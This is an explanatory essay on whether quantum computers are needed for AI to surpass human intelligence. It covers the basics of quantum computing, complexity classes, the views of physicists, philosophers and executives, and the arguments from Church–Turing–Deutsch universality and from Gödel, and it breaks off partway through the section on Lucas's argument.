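# Whether Quantum Computers Are Necessary for Machine Intelligence to Exceed Human Intelligence

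## What the claim means and the computing ideas behind it

A quantum computer calculates with the states of quantum objects, such as single ions or small superconducting circuits, and on some problems it needs far fewer steps than any method known for an ordinary computer. Large AI models need enormous amounts of computation, so it is easy to connect the two. In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Chad Orzel (2025) writes that after Google announced a result with one of its quantum chips in 2025, people kept asking him, "Don't we need quantum computers to make AI work?" He answered no, because the speed-up exists only for a narrow class of problems. A quantum computer could also run any ordinary program, he wrote, but so could a bag of pennies with rules for flipping them.

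The question of whether machine intelligence needs quantum computers to exceed human intelligence combines three claims, and different evidence bears on each. All three contrast quantum computers with classical computers, whose bits are always definitely 0 or 1. Every chip now used for AI is classical, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI computation and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

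| Claim about quantum hardware | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary in principle | No classical computer, however large or slow, could exceed human intelligence | A proof that some classical program could do it, even one too slow to run |
| Necessary in practice | A classical computer could do it, but only with more time, energy or money than will ever be available | A classical machine that does it at a bearable cost |
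| Useful | Quantum hardware would make some part of the work faster or cheaper | Evidence that it speeds up nothing that matters to AI |

People shift between these three claims. A demonstration that a quantum chip trains some model ten times faster would support the third claim but not the other two. Orzel's argument that most computing problems lack the structure a quantum machine can exploit counts against the second and third claims but not the first, which is usually about minds and only secondarily about speed.

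### Intelligence and consciousness

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify, however strong, because the machine has to outdo the best people at nearly all mental work, including proving theorems, running a company, writing software and persuading others.

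Bostrom's definition concerns only performance, and leaves open how the machine works and whether it has any experiences. This matters because some of the best-known quantum theories of the mind are theories of consciousness. If human experience does arise from quantum processes in the brain that no classical chip can reproduce, then a classical machine has no experience of that kind, but it might still be good at proving theorems or planning company strategy. Ruling that out would take a further premise, either that some cognitive task is impossible without consciousness or that the same quantum process that produces experience also solves problems. The mathematician Roger Penrose does argue for a link of this sort, but it needs evidence separate from any evidence that experience is a quantum process.

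### Bits, Turing machines and qubits

The standard model of a classical computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head writes, where it moves and which state the machine enters next. It would be impractical to use, but with enough tape and time it can compute anything a laptop or a data centre can. The claim that quantum computers are necessary in principle therefore depends on whether human-level thought includes hypercomputation, which means computing something that no Turing machine can.

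A quantum computer replaces bits with qubits. The lecture notes of de Wolf (2019), *Quantum Computing*, which he last revised in August 2026, describe a qubit by two complex numbers called amplitudes, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1:

α₀|0⟩ + α₁|1⟩, with |α₀|² + |α₁|² = 1.

Such a combination is a superposition. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. A measurement yields 0 with probability |α₀|² and 1 with probability |α₁|². It leaves the qubit in the state that was found, and any other information in the amplitudes is lost. Between measurements, the machine applies gates, which are reversible operations that mix the amplitudes according to fixed rules.

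The Hadamard gate shows how a qubit differs from a coin toss. Applied to a qubit in state 0, the gate gives both values the amplitude 1/√2, so a measurement at this point would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the gate is applied again without a measurement in between, the two contributions to the amplitude of 1 are +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the two contributions to the amplitude of 0 are both +1/2, which add up to 1. The qubit is then always measured as 0. This cancelling and reinforcing of amplitudes is called interference. A coin tossed twice stays random because probabilities are never negative and so can't cancel.

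Several qubits can also be entangled, which means that their joint state cannot be described one qubit at a time. In the two-qubit state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, neither qubit has a value of its own, but if a measurement finds the first to be 0, the second is also 0. Describing a general state of n qubits requires 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, which is about a thousand for 10 qubits and about a million billion for 50.

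This huge number does not by itself explain the power of quantum computers, though popular accounts often treat it as the source. De Wolf points out that a probability distribution over n ordinary coins also takes about 2ⁿ numbers to write down if the coins can be correlated, yet this doesn't make the coins a powerful computer. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, which lets them interfere.

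### Why it cannot try every answer at once

Quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) that the fundamental mistake in popular accounts of the field is to say that a quantum computer tries all possible answers in parallel and picks the best. This is the most common explanation of quantum computing.

If an ordinary program can compute a function f, a quantum circuit can run f once on an equal superposition of all 2ⁿ n-bit inputs. The resulting state contains every input z paired with its value f(z), but a measurement returns only one pair, chosen at random, and destroys the rest. If only one of 2⁵⁰ candidates is the right answer, the chance of seeing it is one in 2⁵⁰, the same as with a random guess.

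Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that no measurement on n qubits can extract more than n bits of information about data stored in them. Drucker and de Wolf (2009) explain in *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* that n qubits are therefore no better for storing information than n ordinary bits, or 2n bits if sender and receiver already share entangled qubits. Someone who encodes n bits in m qubits can recover the whole string with an average probability of at most 2ᵐ/2ⁿ. For 20 bits in 10 qubits, that is about one in a thousand, the same as storing 10 of the bits and guessing the rest.

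A quantum algorithm must arrange interference so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to right answers add up, even though the right answers aren't known in advance. The smallest example is Deutsch's problem. A black box computes a function f that takes one bit and returns one bit, and the task is to determine whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. A classical machine must query the box twice. A quantum machine prepares an equal superposition of 0 and 1, queries the box once so that each branch picks up a minus sign if its value is 1, and then applies a Hadamard gate. The qubit ends as 0 if the two signs agree and as 1 if they differ. Measuring it therefore reveals whether f(0) and f(1) are equal, but not what either value is.

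So the gain depends on how well the question fits the way the data are accessed. Svozil (2026), in *Answer Partitions and Oracle Access Determine Quantum Query Complexity*, shows that a small change in access can remove the gain. If the box in Deutsch's problem adds its answer into a three-level register instead of a two-level one, classical queries still return the same values, but the exact quantum method now needs two queries and loses its advantage. For the parity of N bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), the best exact quantum method needs half as many queries as the classical one, rounded up. Svozil also checked all 35 ways of splitting the eight three-bit strings into two equal groups and found that quantum access helps with 20 of them, never by more than a factor of two. These are toy problems, and he warns against inferring a trend for large ones from the percentages.

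Much bigger gaps exist, but some depend on requiring the classical machine to be certain. In the Deutsch–Jozsa problem, the input is a list of N bits that are either all the same or split exactly half and half. A quantum computer can tell the two cases apart with one consultation of the list, while a classical machine that must never err needs N/2 + 1 in the worst case. If the classical machine is allowed an occasional mistake, a few random samples are enough. If any two differ, the list is mixed, and if they all agree, it is very probably uniform.

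### BPP and BQP

Computer scientists compare machines by how the running time grows with the size of the problem. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a classical computer with access to random numbers can solve in polynomial time, with at most a one-third chance of error on every input. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers. The one-third limit is arbitrary, because repeating the run and taking the majority answer quickly makes the chance of error tiny.

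Every problem in BPP is also in BQP, because a quantum computer can toss coins and run classical circuits. Most experts believe that BQP is larger, but nobody has proved it. The standard example is factoring large integers. Peter Shor found an efficient quantum algorithm for it in 1994, and nobody has found an efficient classical one. De Wolf explains that a proof that BQP is larger is unlikely soon, because it would also settle whether some problems that need only modest memory require more than polynomial time, a question that has been open since the 1960s.

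Researchers generally believe that the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, lie outside BQP, so even quantum computers could not solve them efficiently. These include many scheduling and route-planning problems. The classes describe how the computation required grows with the size of the input, so they can mislead about a particular task. Aaronson points out that on small inputs the quantum method will be slower and more expensive than the classical one, even when it is faster on large enough inputs.

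### The price of simulating a quantum computer

A classical computer can calculate everything a quantum computer does. One way is to add up the contributions to an outcome's amplitude from every path through the circuit, one path at a time. This takes little memory, because the program can reuse the same space for each path, but the number of paths grows exponentially and so does the time. Watrous (2008), in *Quantum Computational Complexity*, notes that nobody knows an efficient way to simulate quantum computers in general, and that there would be little reason to build them if such a method were known.

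The more direct way is to store all the amplitudes and update them gate by gate. At the usual precision each amplitude takes 16 bytes, so 50 qubits need 2⁵⁰ × 16 bytes, or about 18 petabytes. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) describes a record 50-qubit simulation on JUPITER, a machine in Jülich with some 24,000 processor units. Its usable memory was only an eighth of what 50 qubits require, so the team compressed each amplitude into 2 bytes, which reduced precision and added computing time. Compression makes room for only a few more qubits, because each one doubles the memory needed. At 16 bytes an amplitude, 60 qubits would take about 18 exabytes, a thousand times as much as 50.

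Those figures are for arbitrary circuits. Shortcuts can save a great deal of computation when entanglement is limited or the circuit has some other regularity. For example, De Raedt and colleagues report that a general-purpose simulator of 48 qubits factored 65,531 using Shor's algorithm, while a program written only for that algorithm factored 549,755,813,701.

The simulation result rules out one version of the strongest claim. If a standard quantum computer could exceed human intelligence, some classical program could compute the same behaviour, though perhaps extremely slowly. Anyone who holds that quantum hardware is necessary in principle must therefore appeal to physics that standard quantum computers do not use either. Quantum computers could still be necessary in practice. The best argument for this is the exponential amount of computation a classical computer needs to imitate a quantum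 one, but that matters for AI only if intelligence requires the kind of calculation that quantum computers are good at.

### Quantum physics inside an ordinary chip

Some of the confusion arises because ordinary chips already depend on quantum mechanics, which governs how electrons behave in silicon and makes it possible for transistors to switch. An ordinary processor is still a classical computer rather than a quantum one, because its circuits hold each bit at one of two voltage levels. De Wolf observes that as components shrink, chipmakers go to great lengths to suppress quantum effects so that the bits keep behaving classically.

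A quantum computer, by contrast, has to maintain superpositions and control them, and contact with the surroundings destroys them, a process called decoherence. The known remedy is error correction, which spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over dozens or even thousands of physical ones. A quantum computer is therefore a different kind of machine, not a smaller version of a conventional chip. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the Simons Foundation's *A Quantum Continuation for Moore's Law?* states that quantum computers are not the answer to its end. In the brain, every molecule in a neuron obeys quantum mechanics, but this alone doesn't tell us whether neurons compute with superpositions.

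### What a proof of necessity would need

To show that quantum computers are necessary in practice, somebody would have to name a task that meets three conditions:

1. A machine cannot have superhuman general intelligence without performing the task.
2. No classical computer can perform it at a feasible cost.
3. A quantum computer can.

Factoring very large numbers probably meets the second condition, and the third once big enough quantum computers exist. It fails the first, because the best human minds cannot do it either and are not considered less intelligent for that. Perfect play in a complicated board game fails the third condition. De Wolf describes a quantum algorithm that evaluates a game with N possible final positions by looking at roughly √N of them, where a classical program may have to look at nearly all. With 10¹⁰⁰ final positions, the quantum algorithm would still have to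 look at about 10⁵⁰, which is far out of reach for either kind of computer. Intelligence does not require perfect play anyway, since a program only has to play better than people.

Simulating large molecules is a more serious candidate, because a superhuman chemist might want to do it constantly. But human chemists leave such calculations to instruments and software. A classical AI could likewise send them to a quantum computer while still running on classical hardware itself.

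The second condition is the hardest to establish. It covers every classical method, including those that nobody has invented yet, and Aaronson notes that over the past few decades conjectured quantum speed-ups have repeatedly disappeared when somebody found a classical algorithm that did about as well. Researchers call this dequantization. Nobody has proved that BQP is larger than BPP, so the best evidence anyone can offer is the kind that exists for factoring, where capable people have long tried and failed to find a fast classical algorithm. The standard is even stricter for intelligence. People reason with approximations and make many mistakes, so a machine can surpass them while doing the same. The task would therefore have to be too hard for classical computers even when a good approximate answer is enough.

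## The main positions and who holds them

Mathematicians, philosophers, physicists and people in the computer industry have taken positions on this question, but few have argued with each other directly. Their views range from the claim that no ordinary computer could ever think as people do to the claim that quantum computing has almost nothing to do with AI. Several of them run or work for companies that build quantum computers and so have a commercial interest in the answer, which is a reason to give their arguments more weight than their job titles.

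### Physics that ordinary computers lack

Roger Penrose argues that mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed set of rules could prove, and he concludes that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can imitate. The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this process might occur in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons, and the two men developed the idea into a theory of consciousness called Orch-OR. Standard quantum computers do not use the process Penrose proposes, which belongs to a theory of physics that nobody has completed. If he is right, a machine with human understanding would need hardware unlike anything that IBM or Google is building.

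The philosopher David Pearce reaches a related conclusion without proposing any new physics. He starts from the binding problem. When someone watches a red ball roll across a table, separate groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion, yet the person sees one moving ball. Pearce argues in a 2010 conference abstract, *Quantum computing: the first 540 million years*, that no classical computer can produce such a unified percept.

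Pearce reasons that the bits of a classical machine each have their own definite value and stay separate however they are wired together, whereas a superposition is a single physical state even when it extends over many particles. He therefore proposes that we see a ball as one object because the neurons that register its features briefly share a superposition, and he takes the unity of experience as direct evidence that the brain is a quantum computer. He argues that natural selection favoured this because it lets an animal model its surroundings in almost real time. Language and formal reasoning came much later, and he describes them as a "slow, brittle virtual machine" running on top of the quantum one. In his view, the hard part of intelligence is perceiving and moving through a messy world, so beating people at arithmetic or chess would be weak evidence that a machine had exceeded human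 intelligence.

Some of Pearce's best examples come from neurology. *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology* (Pearce, 2026), the slides for a talk in Berkeley in May 2026, lists disorders in which binding partly fails. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see motion. Both conditions are badly disabling, which supports his view that binding is useful but doesn't show that it is a quantum process. The usual objection to quantum binding is that superpositions in a warm brain collapse far too quickly to matter. Pearce accepts the very short lifetimes and replies that each brief coherent state could still hold one "frame" of experience.

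In 2010 Pearce predicted that digital computers would never be interestingly conscious and would never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require binding. He relies only on standard quantum mechanics, so a classical computer could calculate the same behaviour if it had enough time. His prediction about tasks therefore amounts to a claim that quantum hardware is necessary in practice.

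Pearce has since abandoned much of that position. In his 2026 slides, he predicts that people will soon build "quasi-superintelligences" on classical machines, though these will not be minds. He says such machines lack experience and whatever knowledge only experience can give. In 2010 he thought artificial quantum computers might have unified consciousness of some unknown kind, but he now thinks they probably could not support minds that feel pleasure and pain. He asks his audience to believe his account of binding only if experiments find the superpositions it predicts.

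### Quantum hardware as a practical requirement

Two company executives have explicitly claimed that quantum computers are a practical necessity. Peter Chapman became chief executive of IonQ, a quantum computing company in Maryland, in May 2019. *Amazon Prime Boss Named CEO of Google-Backed Quantum Computing Startup* (Hackett, 2019) reports that Chapman began programming at MIT's AI laboratory at 16 and later ran a company inspired by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Within months of taking the job, he told GeekWire, "I think you need a quantum computer to solve strong AI," meaning human-like general intelligence. He added that he wanted his own quantum computer so that he could finish the problem.

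Chapman explained his reasons to VentureBeat in the spring of 2020. He said early researchers treated the neuron as the brain's smallest computing unit and the brain as an electrical machine much like a classical computer. They linked artificial neurons into networks and had "very limited success", he said, two and a half years before ChatGPT was released. He believes the brain is an electrochemical computer that works partly through chemical interactions in the dendrites that receive a neuron's signals, the axon that sends them and the synapses where neurons meet. He said today's computers cannot simulate that chemistry and, even with Moore's law, won't be able to "after a million years". He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that nature isn't classical and that a simulation of it had better be quantum mechanical, and concluded that strong AI is probably quantum mechanical too.

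A rough calculation supports the figure of a million years. If each extra particle in an exact quantum simulation doubles the work, and computing power doubles every two years, engineers can add one particle every two years. After a million years they could simulate half a million particles, but a single neuron contains many trillions of atoms. However, the argument lacks a reason to think that a machine must reproduce the chemistry in such detail. Exact simulation would be unnecessary if a coarser description of a neuron captures what matters for thought, or if a machine can be intelligent without copying neurons at all.

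Chapman was much less sure about quantum computers and machine learning, the approach behind nearly all current AI. He told VentureBeat that he had not spent enough time to understand the subject and did not know whether quantum computers would help. In a later email he said the likely gains were better optimisation, shorter training and the ability to consider more possibilities. He expected training to become faster because a quantum computer works on a problem in parallel, an idea close to the popular picture that Aaronson calls the fundamental mistake about the field.

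IonQ sold computing time on machines that use charged ytterbium atoms as qubits, and customers were to reach them through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Chapman said that IonQ had no staff to spare for machine learning and would leave that work to its customers. The company's chief scientist, Chris Monroe, told GeekWire in 2019 that it was computing with somewhat more than 20 qubits, few enough for an ordinary laptop to simulate.

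Ryan Welsh, who was chief executive of the Californian software company Kyndi, made the stronger statement. AI Time Journal's *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Quantum Computing* (2022) quotes him as saying, "Quantum computing is necessary to reach Artificial General Intelligence." One of his reasons is that a generally intelligent system would have to query an enormous structure of knowledge, and a classical machine would not return an answer before the heat death of the universe. He said that the methods AI researchers use now are shortcuts, which they need only because they lack the computing power.

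Such searches grow quickly. If a program must link ten facts to reach an answer and has a thousand candidates for each, there are 10³⁰ chains to check, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion chains a second. But people answer questions by using shortcuts instead of searching through everything they know. Welsh would have to explain why a machine could never use such shortcuts to exceed human intelligence.

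His other reason concerns how machines represent knowledge. Older, symbolic AI stores facts and rules as separate items, which calls for discrete mathematics. Machine learning turns words into long lists of numbers and uses continuous mathematics. Welsh thinks a representation taken from quantum field theory, in which concepts take the role of particles in a field, could unite the two. But using mathematics from quantum theory does not require a quantum computer.

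Kyndi's own work illustrates the difference. ArnoldIT's *Kyndi* (2022) lists the company's patents, including one from December 2021 for emulating "quantum-like" computation on classical processors. Kyndi's products were programs for reading and searching documents. According to Notre Dame's *AI Has Some Explaining to Do*, a pharmaceutical company used Kyndi's software to analyse thousands of factory audits in 90 minutes, a job that had taken 60 people three months. The data company Qlik bought Kyndi's patents and technology in January 2024, and CRN's *Qlik Expands Unstructured Data Analysis Capabilities With Acquisition* describes them as language processing and generative AI.

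### The forecast that AI will become quantum

*Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), an essay in the journal Daedalus by Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, is about where AI will end up rather than what it needs to exceed human intelligence. Spiropulu is a particle physicist at the California Institute of Technology and a co-founder of a quantum networking company. Neven founded and leads Google's quantum AI laboratory. They define quantum AI as AI "with access to quantum computational resources", which would include a conventional language model that could send problems to a quantum processor.

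They argue that any machine has to hold information in some arrangement of matter, so the laws of physics determine which operations it can perform. Quantum mechanics allows operations that classical computers do not use. They conclude that the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest kind of computation that physics allows, and so will be quantum. If a future theory of quantum gravity permits something more powerful still, they expect AI to use that too. They predict that all this will have happened by the time AI turns one hundred, which would be around 2050, since they put the age of the field at about 75 years.

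They support the argument with tasks that classical AI cannot do well. They write that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. For many problems that involve finding a good solution among a huge number of combinations, a quantum computer finds an equally good one in quadratically fewer steps, and occasionally exponentially fewer. They also expect quantum hardware to reduce the cost of training large neural networks.

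Other examples concern data that nobody can collect any other way. In a fusion experiment, physicists need to know how hot, dense fuel slows a fast particle, but the right conditions last less than about a billionth of a second. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that one second of such measurements would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A quantum computer could simulate the process to produce training data for a classical model. It could also take in a sensor's quantum state directly, before a measurement destroys most of the information. In 2022, Google researchers and their collaborators reported that a machine working this way can learn certain properties of a quantum system from exponentially fewer examples.

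All these comparisons are between quantum AI and classical AI, not between classical AI and people. In discussing games, they note that Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and that AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, both on classical hardware. They suggest that a quantum AI could plausibly defeat a purely classical one at either game, but both machines would already play better than any human. Factoring and plasma physics, at the scale they describe, are also beyond any unaided person. Their forecast would still be correct if classical AI surpassed people at nearly everything in one decade and lost to quantum AI in a later one.

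What engineers build depends on cost as well as on what physics allows, and an older technology can remain in use after a more powerful one is invented if most tasks don't need the extra power. Researchers have proposed quantum versions of most machine learning methods, often with theoretical arguments for why they should work better. Spiropulu and Neven write "We don't know yet" about whether those advantages matter in practice, because today's quantum computers are too small for realistic tests.

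They suggest that quantum hardware may be indispensable for only one purpose, expanding human consciousness. If quantum processes give rise to consciousness and free will, as Neven and several colleagues have proposed, then only quantum AI could do this. Even if that is true, it would not settle whether a machine without conscious experience could do better work than people.

### Useful but not required

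David Cox, IBM's vice-president for AI models, sees quantum computers as partners for AI. He thinks it is a mistake to see the two as rivals, because quantum computers will always be able to do some things that no other computer can. He spoke to The Economist for its article of 29 July 2026, *AI and quantum computers will be frenemies*, which the Hindustan Times reprinted. Some others in AI now suspect that their models will solve most of the useful problems in chemistry and materials before large quantum computers arrive. One of them, Chad Edwards, left the quantum computing company Quantinuum and co-founded CuspAI, which uses AI to look for new materials.

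He argues that classical chips would do the learning, while quantum computers would supply data to learn from. An AI model that predicts chemical reactions has to learn from millions of examples, and its predictions can only be as good as those examples. Quantum computers should make more accurate simulations possible and so provide better examples. The trained model could then pick out the molecules most worth simulating next, and the results would improve the model again.

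Cox also sees "real opportunities" for quantum computers in training AI models, which now occupies millions of GPUs. His colleague Jerry Chow, who leads IBM's quantum programme, stresses that a quantum machine needs megawatts of power, while the largest AI data centres need gigawatts. That comparison would favour quantum computers only if they could do the same work, and Chow's figures are for whole machines, not for the energy each would use on the same task. Hindustan Times also reports that Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, cut training times for its AI models by 90% with quantum chips from a firm called SQC. Telstra is also an investor in SQC. In 2013 Google and NASA opened a laboratory to speed up machine learning with a specialised quantum computer from D-Wave, but a paper in Nature Physics the next year found that the machine did no better at AI work than a GPU.

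Cox describes quantum computers as an improvement to a technology that already works. Nothing in his account makes them a condition for AI to surpass people, but he does not say outright that AI could do so without them.

### No need for quantum hardware

As a rule of thumb, Orzel tells readers they can stop listening to anyone who calls quantum computing the key to AI, and he has a similar rule for anyone who says it will extend Moore's law. He considers the argument that quantum computing might suit AI because both present-day AI and quantum mechanics consist largely of linear algebra, the mathematics of large tables of numbers. He replies that nobody has shown AI's linear algebra to be the right kind for a quantum speed-up. Even if it were, the job would need far more qubits than exist, and better ones, and current quantum machines change the state of a bit much more slowly than a transistor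 does. He also doubts that quantum effects play a key role in thought, because he knows how fragile they are even in a carefully controlled laboratory. But he isn't enthusiastic about classical AI either, and questions whether the systems of 2025 deserve to be called intelligent at all.

Aaronson's view is more qualified. In Hindustan Times' *Quantum computers promise mathematical superpowers*, another reprint from The Economist in July 2026, he compares a quantum computer to the Space Shuttle. No car can reach orbit, however advanced, but nobody should use the Shuttle to take the children to school. He says a quantum computer has no advantage over an ordinary one for 90% of tasks. He was talking about computing in general, so the analogy leaves open whether intelligence is one of the tasks that benefit from a quantum computer. His point about most tasks makes it more natural to guess that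 it isn't.

David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, argued in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks" that an ordinary general-purpose computer could in principle run a program with human-level intelligence. He argued that what is missing is an understanding of how minds create new explanations.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has offered the most ambitious version of this position. In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern that nature generates. His main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A typical protein could fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways, too many for any computer to try, but AlphaFold learned from known structures to predict the right shape on classical chips. In a 2025 interview, Hassabis suggested that this works because evolution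 and other natural processes preserve only what is stable, so the results have a structure that a learning system can find. He allowed that factoring large numbers might be an exception and could require a quantum computer if the numbers contain no pattern to learn.

Hassabis and Neven both work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, but they disagree on this point. Spiropulu and Neven call it "only partially correct" that classical AI can learn the objects we observe in nature. They grant that classical methods can sometimes closely approximate certain static properties of a molecule in its lowest energy state, but they think those methods are insufficient for describing how the molecule changes over time. Both sides reason from the efficiency of nature. Hassabis infers that natural systems must have patterns simple enough to learn, while Spiropulu and Neven infer that a quantum computer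 must be able to simulate these systems efficiently, because nature is quantum. Hassabis could be wrong about some molecules and still be right about intelligence, because quantum hardware would be necessary for surpassing people only if human thinking depends on patterns that classical systems cannot learn.

Nick Bostrom's early work belongs with this group, with a reservation. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued from estimates of the brain's processing power and the growth of computer hardware that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He called the idea of useful quantum states in microtubules implausible, but he declined to go into the controversy and assumed for the rest of the paper that quantum phenomena do not matter for modelling the brain's higher functions. Because this is an assumption, the paper is not evidence about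 quantum computing for either side.

It is hard to tell how many researchers have ever thought quantum computers necessary for AI. In 2013 a writer preparing an article on whether robots could take all our jobs asked an online forum whether any academic held that view. The writer had met it only among amateurs, though some of them knew a fair amount about computing. One reply named Pearce, who works outside the universities. Others pointed out that classical computers can simulate quantum ones, or guessed that people who believe in a quantum mind would agree with the claim if asked. The thread is weak evidence about expert opinion, but it fits the pattern since then. The plainest claims that quantum computers are necessary have come from Chapman and Welsh, who were running companies.

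### What each position depends on

The disagreements come down to a handful of factual questions, and some positions depend on several of them at once.

| Position | Who holds it | Factual questions it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Thought depends on physics that ordinary computers lack | Penrose, Hameroff; Pearce for conscious minds, and in 2010 for some real-world tasks | Can people do anything that no program can? Does the brain compute with quantum states? Would a machine without them perform worse, or only lack experience? |
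| Quantum hardware is needed in practice | Chapman, Welsh | How much computation does human-level intelligence take? Will classical chips stop improving before they supply it? Can quantum computers do the work faster, and can anyone build them large enough? |
| The most advanced AI will be quantum | Spiropulu and Neven | Do quantum algorithms beat the best classical ones on tasks that matter to AI? Will the machines be large, fast and cheap enough by about 2050? |
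| Quantum hardware is useful but not required | Cox | Do quantum simulations or quantum training methods improve AI models by enough to justify their cost? Can classical AI surpass people without them? |
| Quantum hardware is not needed | Deutsch, Aaronson, Orzel, Hassabis; Bostrom by assumption | Can a classical program match human thought in principle? Can ordinary chips supply enough computation? How far have classical systems already come against people? |

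## Whether a computer can in principle match human thought

Anyone who says that quantum hardware is necessary in principle has to show that people can do something no ordinary program can. Deutsch argues from physics that ordinary programs can do anything people can, but Penrose argues from mathematical logic that when mathematicians understand why a statement must be true, they are doing something no such program can.

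### The universality argument

In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church conjectured that a Turing machine can compute every function that people would naturally regard as computable. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) turned this into a claim about physics, proposing that a single universal machine, working in finite steps, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch called a simulation perfect if it gives every possible result with the same probability as the original, so that no experiment could tell the two apart. Physicists now call his proposal the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

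For the brain, the argument runs as follows:

1. The brain is a finite physical system, and everything it does follows from the laws of physics.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.
3. So some program, connected to suitable senses and limbs, would respond to any situation as a human brain would.

Deutsch drew this conclusion in his 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. It implies that a machine can match a human being, and exceeding one requires little more. If one program can do what a gifted scientist's brain does, a larger computer could run a thousand such programs together, or run one for the equivalent of ten thousand years of the scientist's life.

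None of the three steps concerns speed, so a simulation that took longer than the age of the universe to finish one thought would satisfy all of them. The argument therefore counts against the claim that quantum hardware is necessary in principle, but not the claim that it is necessary in practice.

The conclusion depends on two empirical claims. One is that the brain is a finite physical system, which would be false if thought required a non-physical soul. The thermodynamics of black holes gives some support to the claim that the brain is finite. Deutsch cites a result that the number of distinguishable states inside a closed surface is finite and depends on the surface's area. For a sphere the size of a brain, the limit is about 10⁶⁸ bits.

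The other claim, that a universal computer can simulate any such system, is harder to establish because it covers laws of physics that nobody has discovered yet. In 1985 Deutsch showed that quantum theory is compatible with it, but he wrote that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. By 2012 he was more confident. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes the full essay, in which he says that he "proved it using the quantum theory of computation" in the 1980s. His earlier wording is more accurate, because a proof from quantum theory shows that nature obeys the claim only if quantum theory is correct.

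Deutsch also described a possible rival theory, which might predict that some device can reveal, within a fixed time, whether any given program will ever halt. No Turing machine can do this. Ordinary computers could test the prediction by running the programs, and would refute the theory if even one program halted after the device had indicated that it never would.

The argument does not require quantum hardware, even though Deutsch's universal machine is a quantum computer. A classical computer can calculate the same probabilities, though much more slowly, and then use random numbers to pick a result. A classical computer can only approximate a continuous system, but a brain is warm and noisy, so a simulation finer than the noise would add nothing. Deutsch notes one other exception, which follows from a theorem of the physicist John Bell. Classical machines that cannot communicate with each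 other cannot reproduce the correlations between separated entangled particles. That restriction does not apply to a single program that simulates the whole brain.

### Gödel's theorem

The opposing argument starts from a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all explicit enough that a machine could check every proof. Gödel showed that if such a system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, it cannot prove some truths of arithmetic.

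He did this by constructing an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, it could verify that proof, so it would also prove that the sentence has a proof, which contradicts the sentence. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence, and the sentence is true because it states exactly that. Gödel's second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

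Penrose uses a version about computer programs, whose proof goes back to Turing. Some programs never halt. For example, a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will run forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Suppose a program A detects such cases. Given a program's number and an input, A halts only if that program would run forever on that input.

When A is given the same number twice, it is a program with a single input, so it has a number, k, in the list of all programs. If A halts on the pair (k, k), then program k runs forever on input k. But program k on input k is the same computation as A on (k, k), so A would both halt and run forever. A therefore does not halt on (k, k). We now know that program k runs forever on input k, but A cannot show this by halting.

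### Lucas's argument and the first replies

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought this result showed that the mind is not a machine. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he reasoned that a machine has finitely many parts, and so finitely many types of operation and built-in assumptions. Somebody could write these down as rules and axioms, and everything the machine asserts would be a theorem of the resulting formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot assert but a person can see is true.

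An engineer could add the machine's Gödel sentence as a new axiom, but the result would be a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. The engineer could also build in a procedure that adds such sentences forever. Lucas replied that the procedure must follow a finite rule, so the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence too. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine and he finds something it cannot do.

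It isn't clear that people can keep beating ever more elaborate machines in this way. Turing showed in 1939 that someone who keeps adding statements of consistency, through a long enough series of infinite stages, can eventually prove every true statement that some program never halts. But *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) confirms that no single procedure lays out all the stages in advance. A person would have to keep finding new ones, and nobody has shown that people can always do so.

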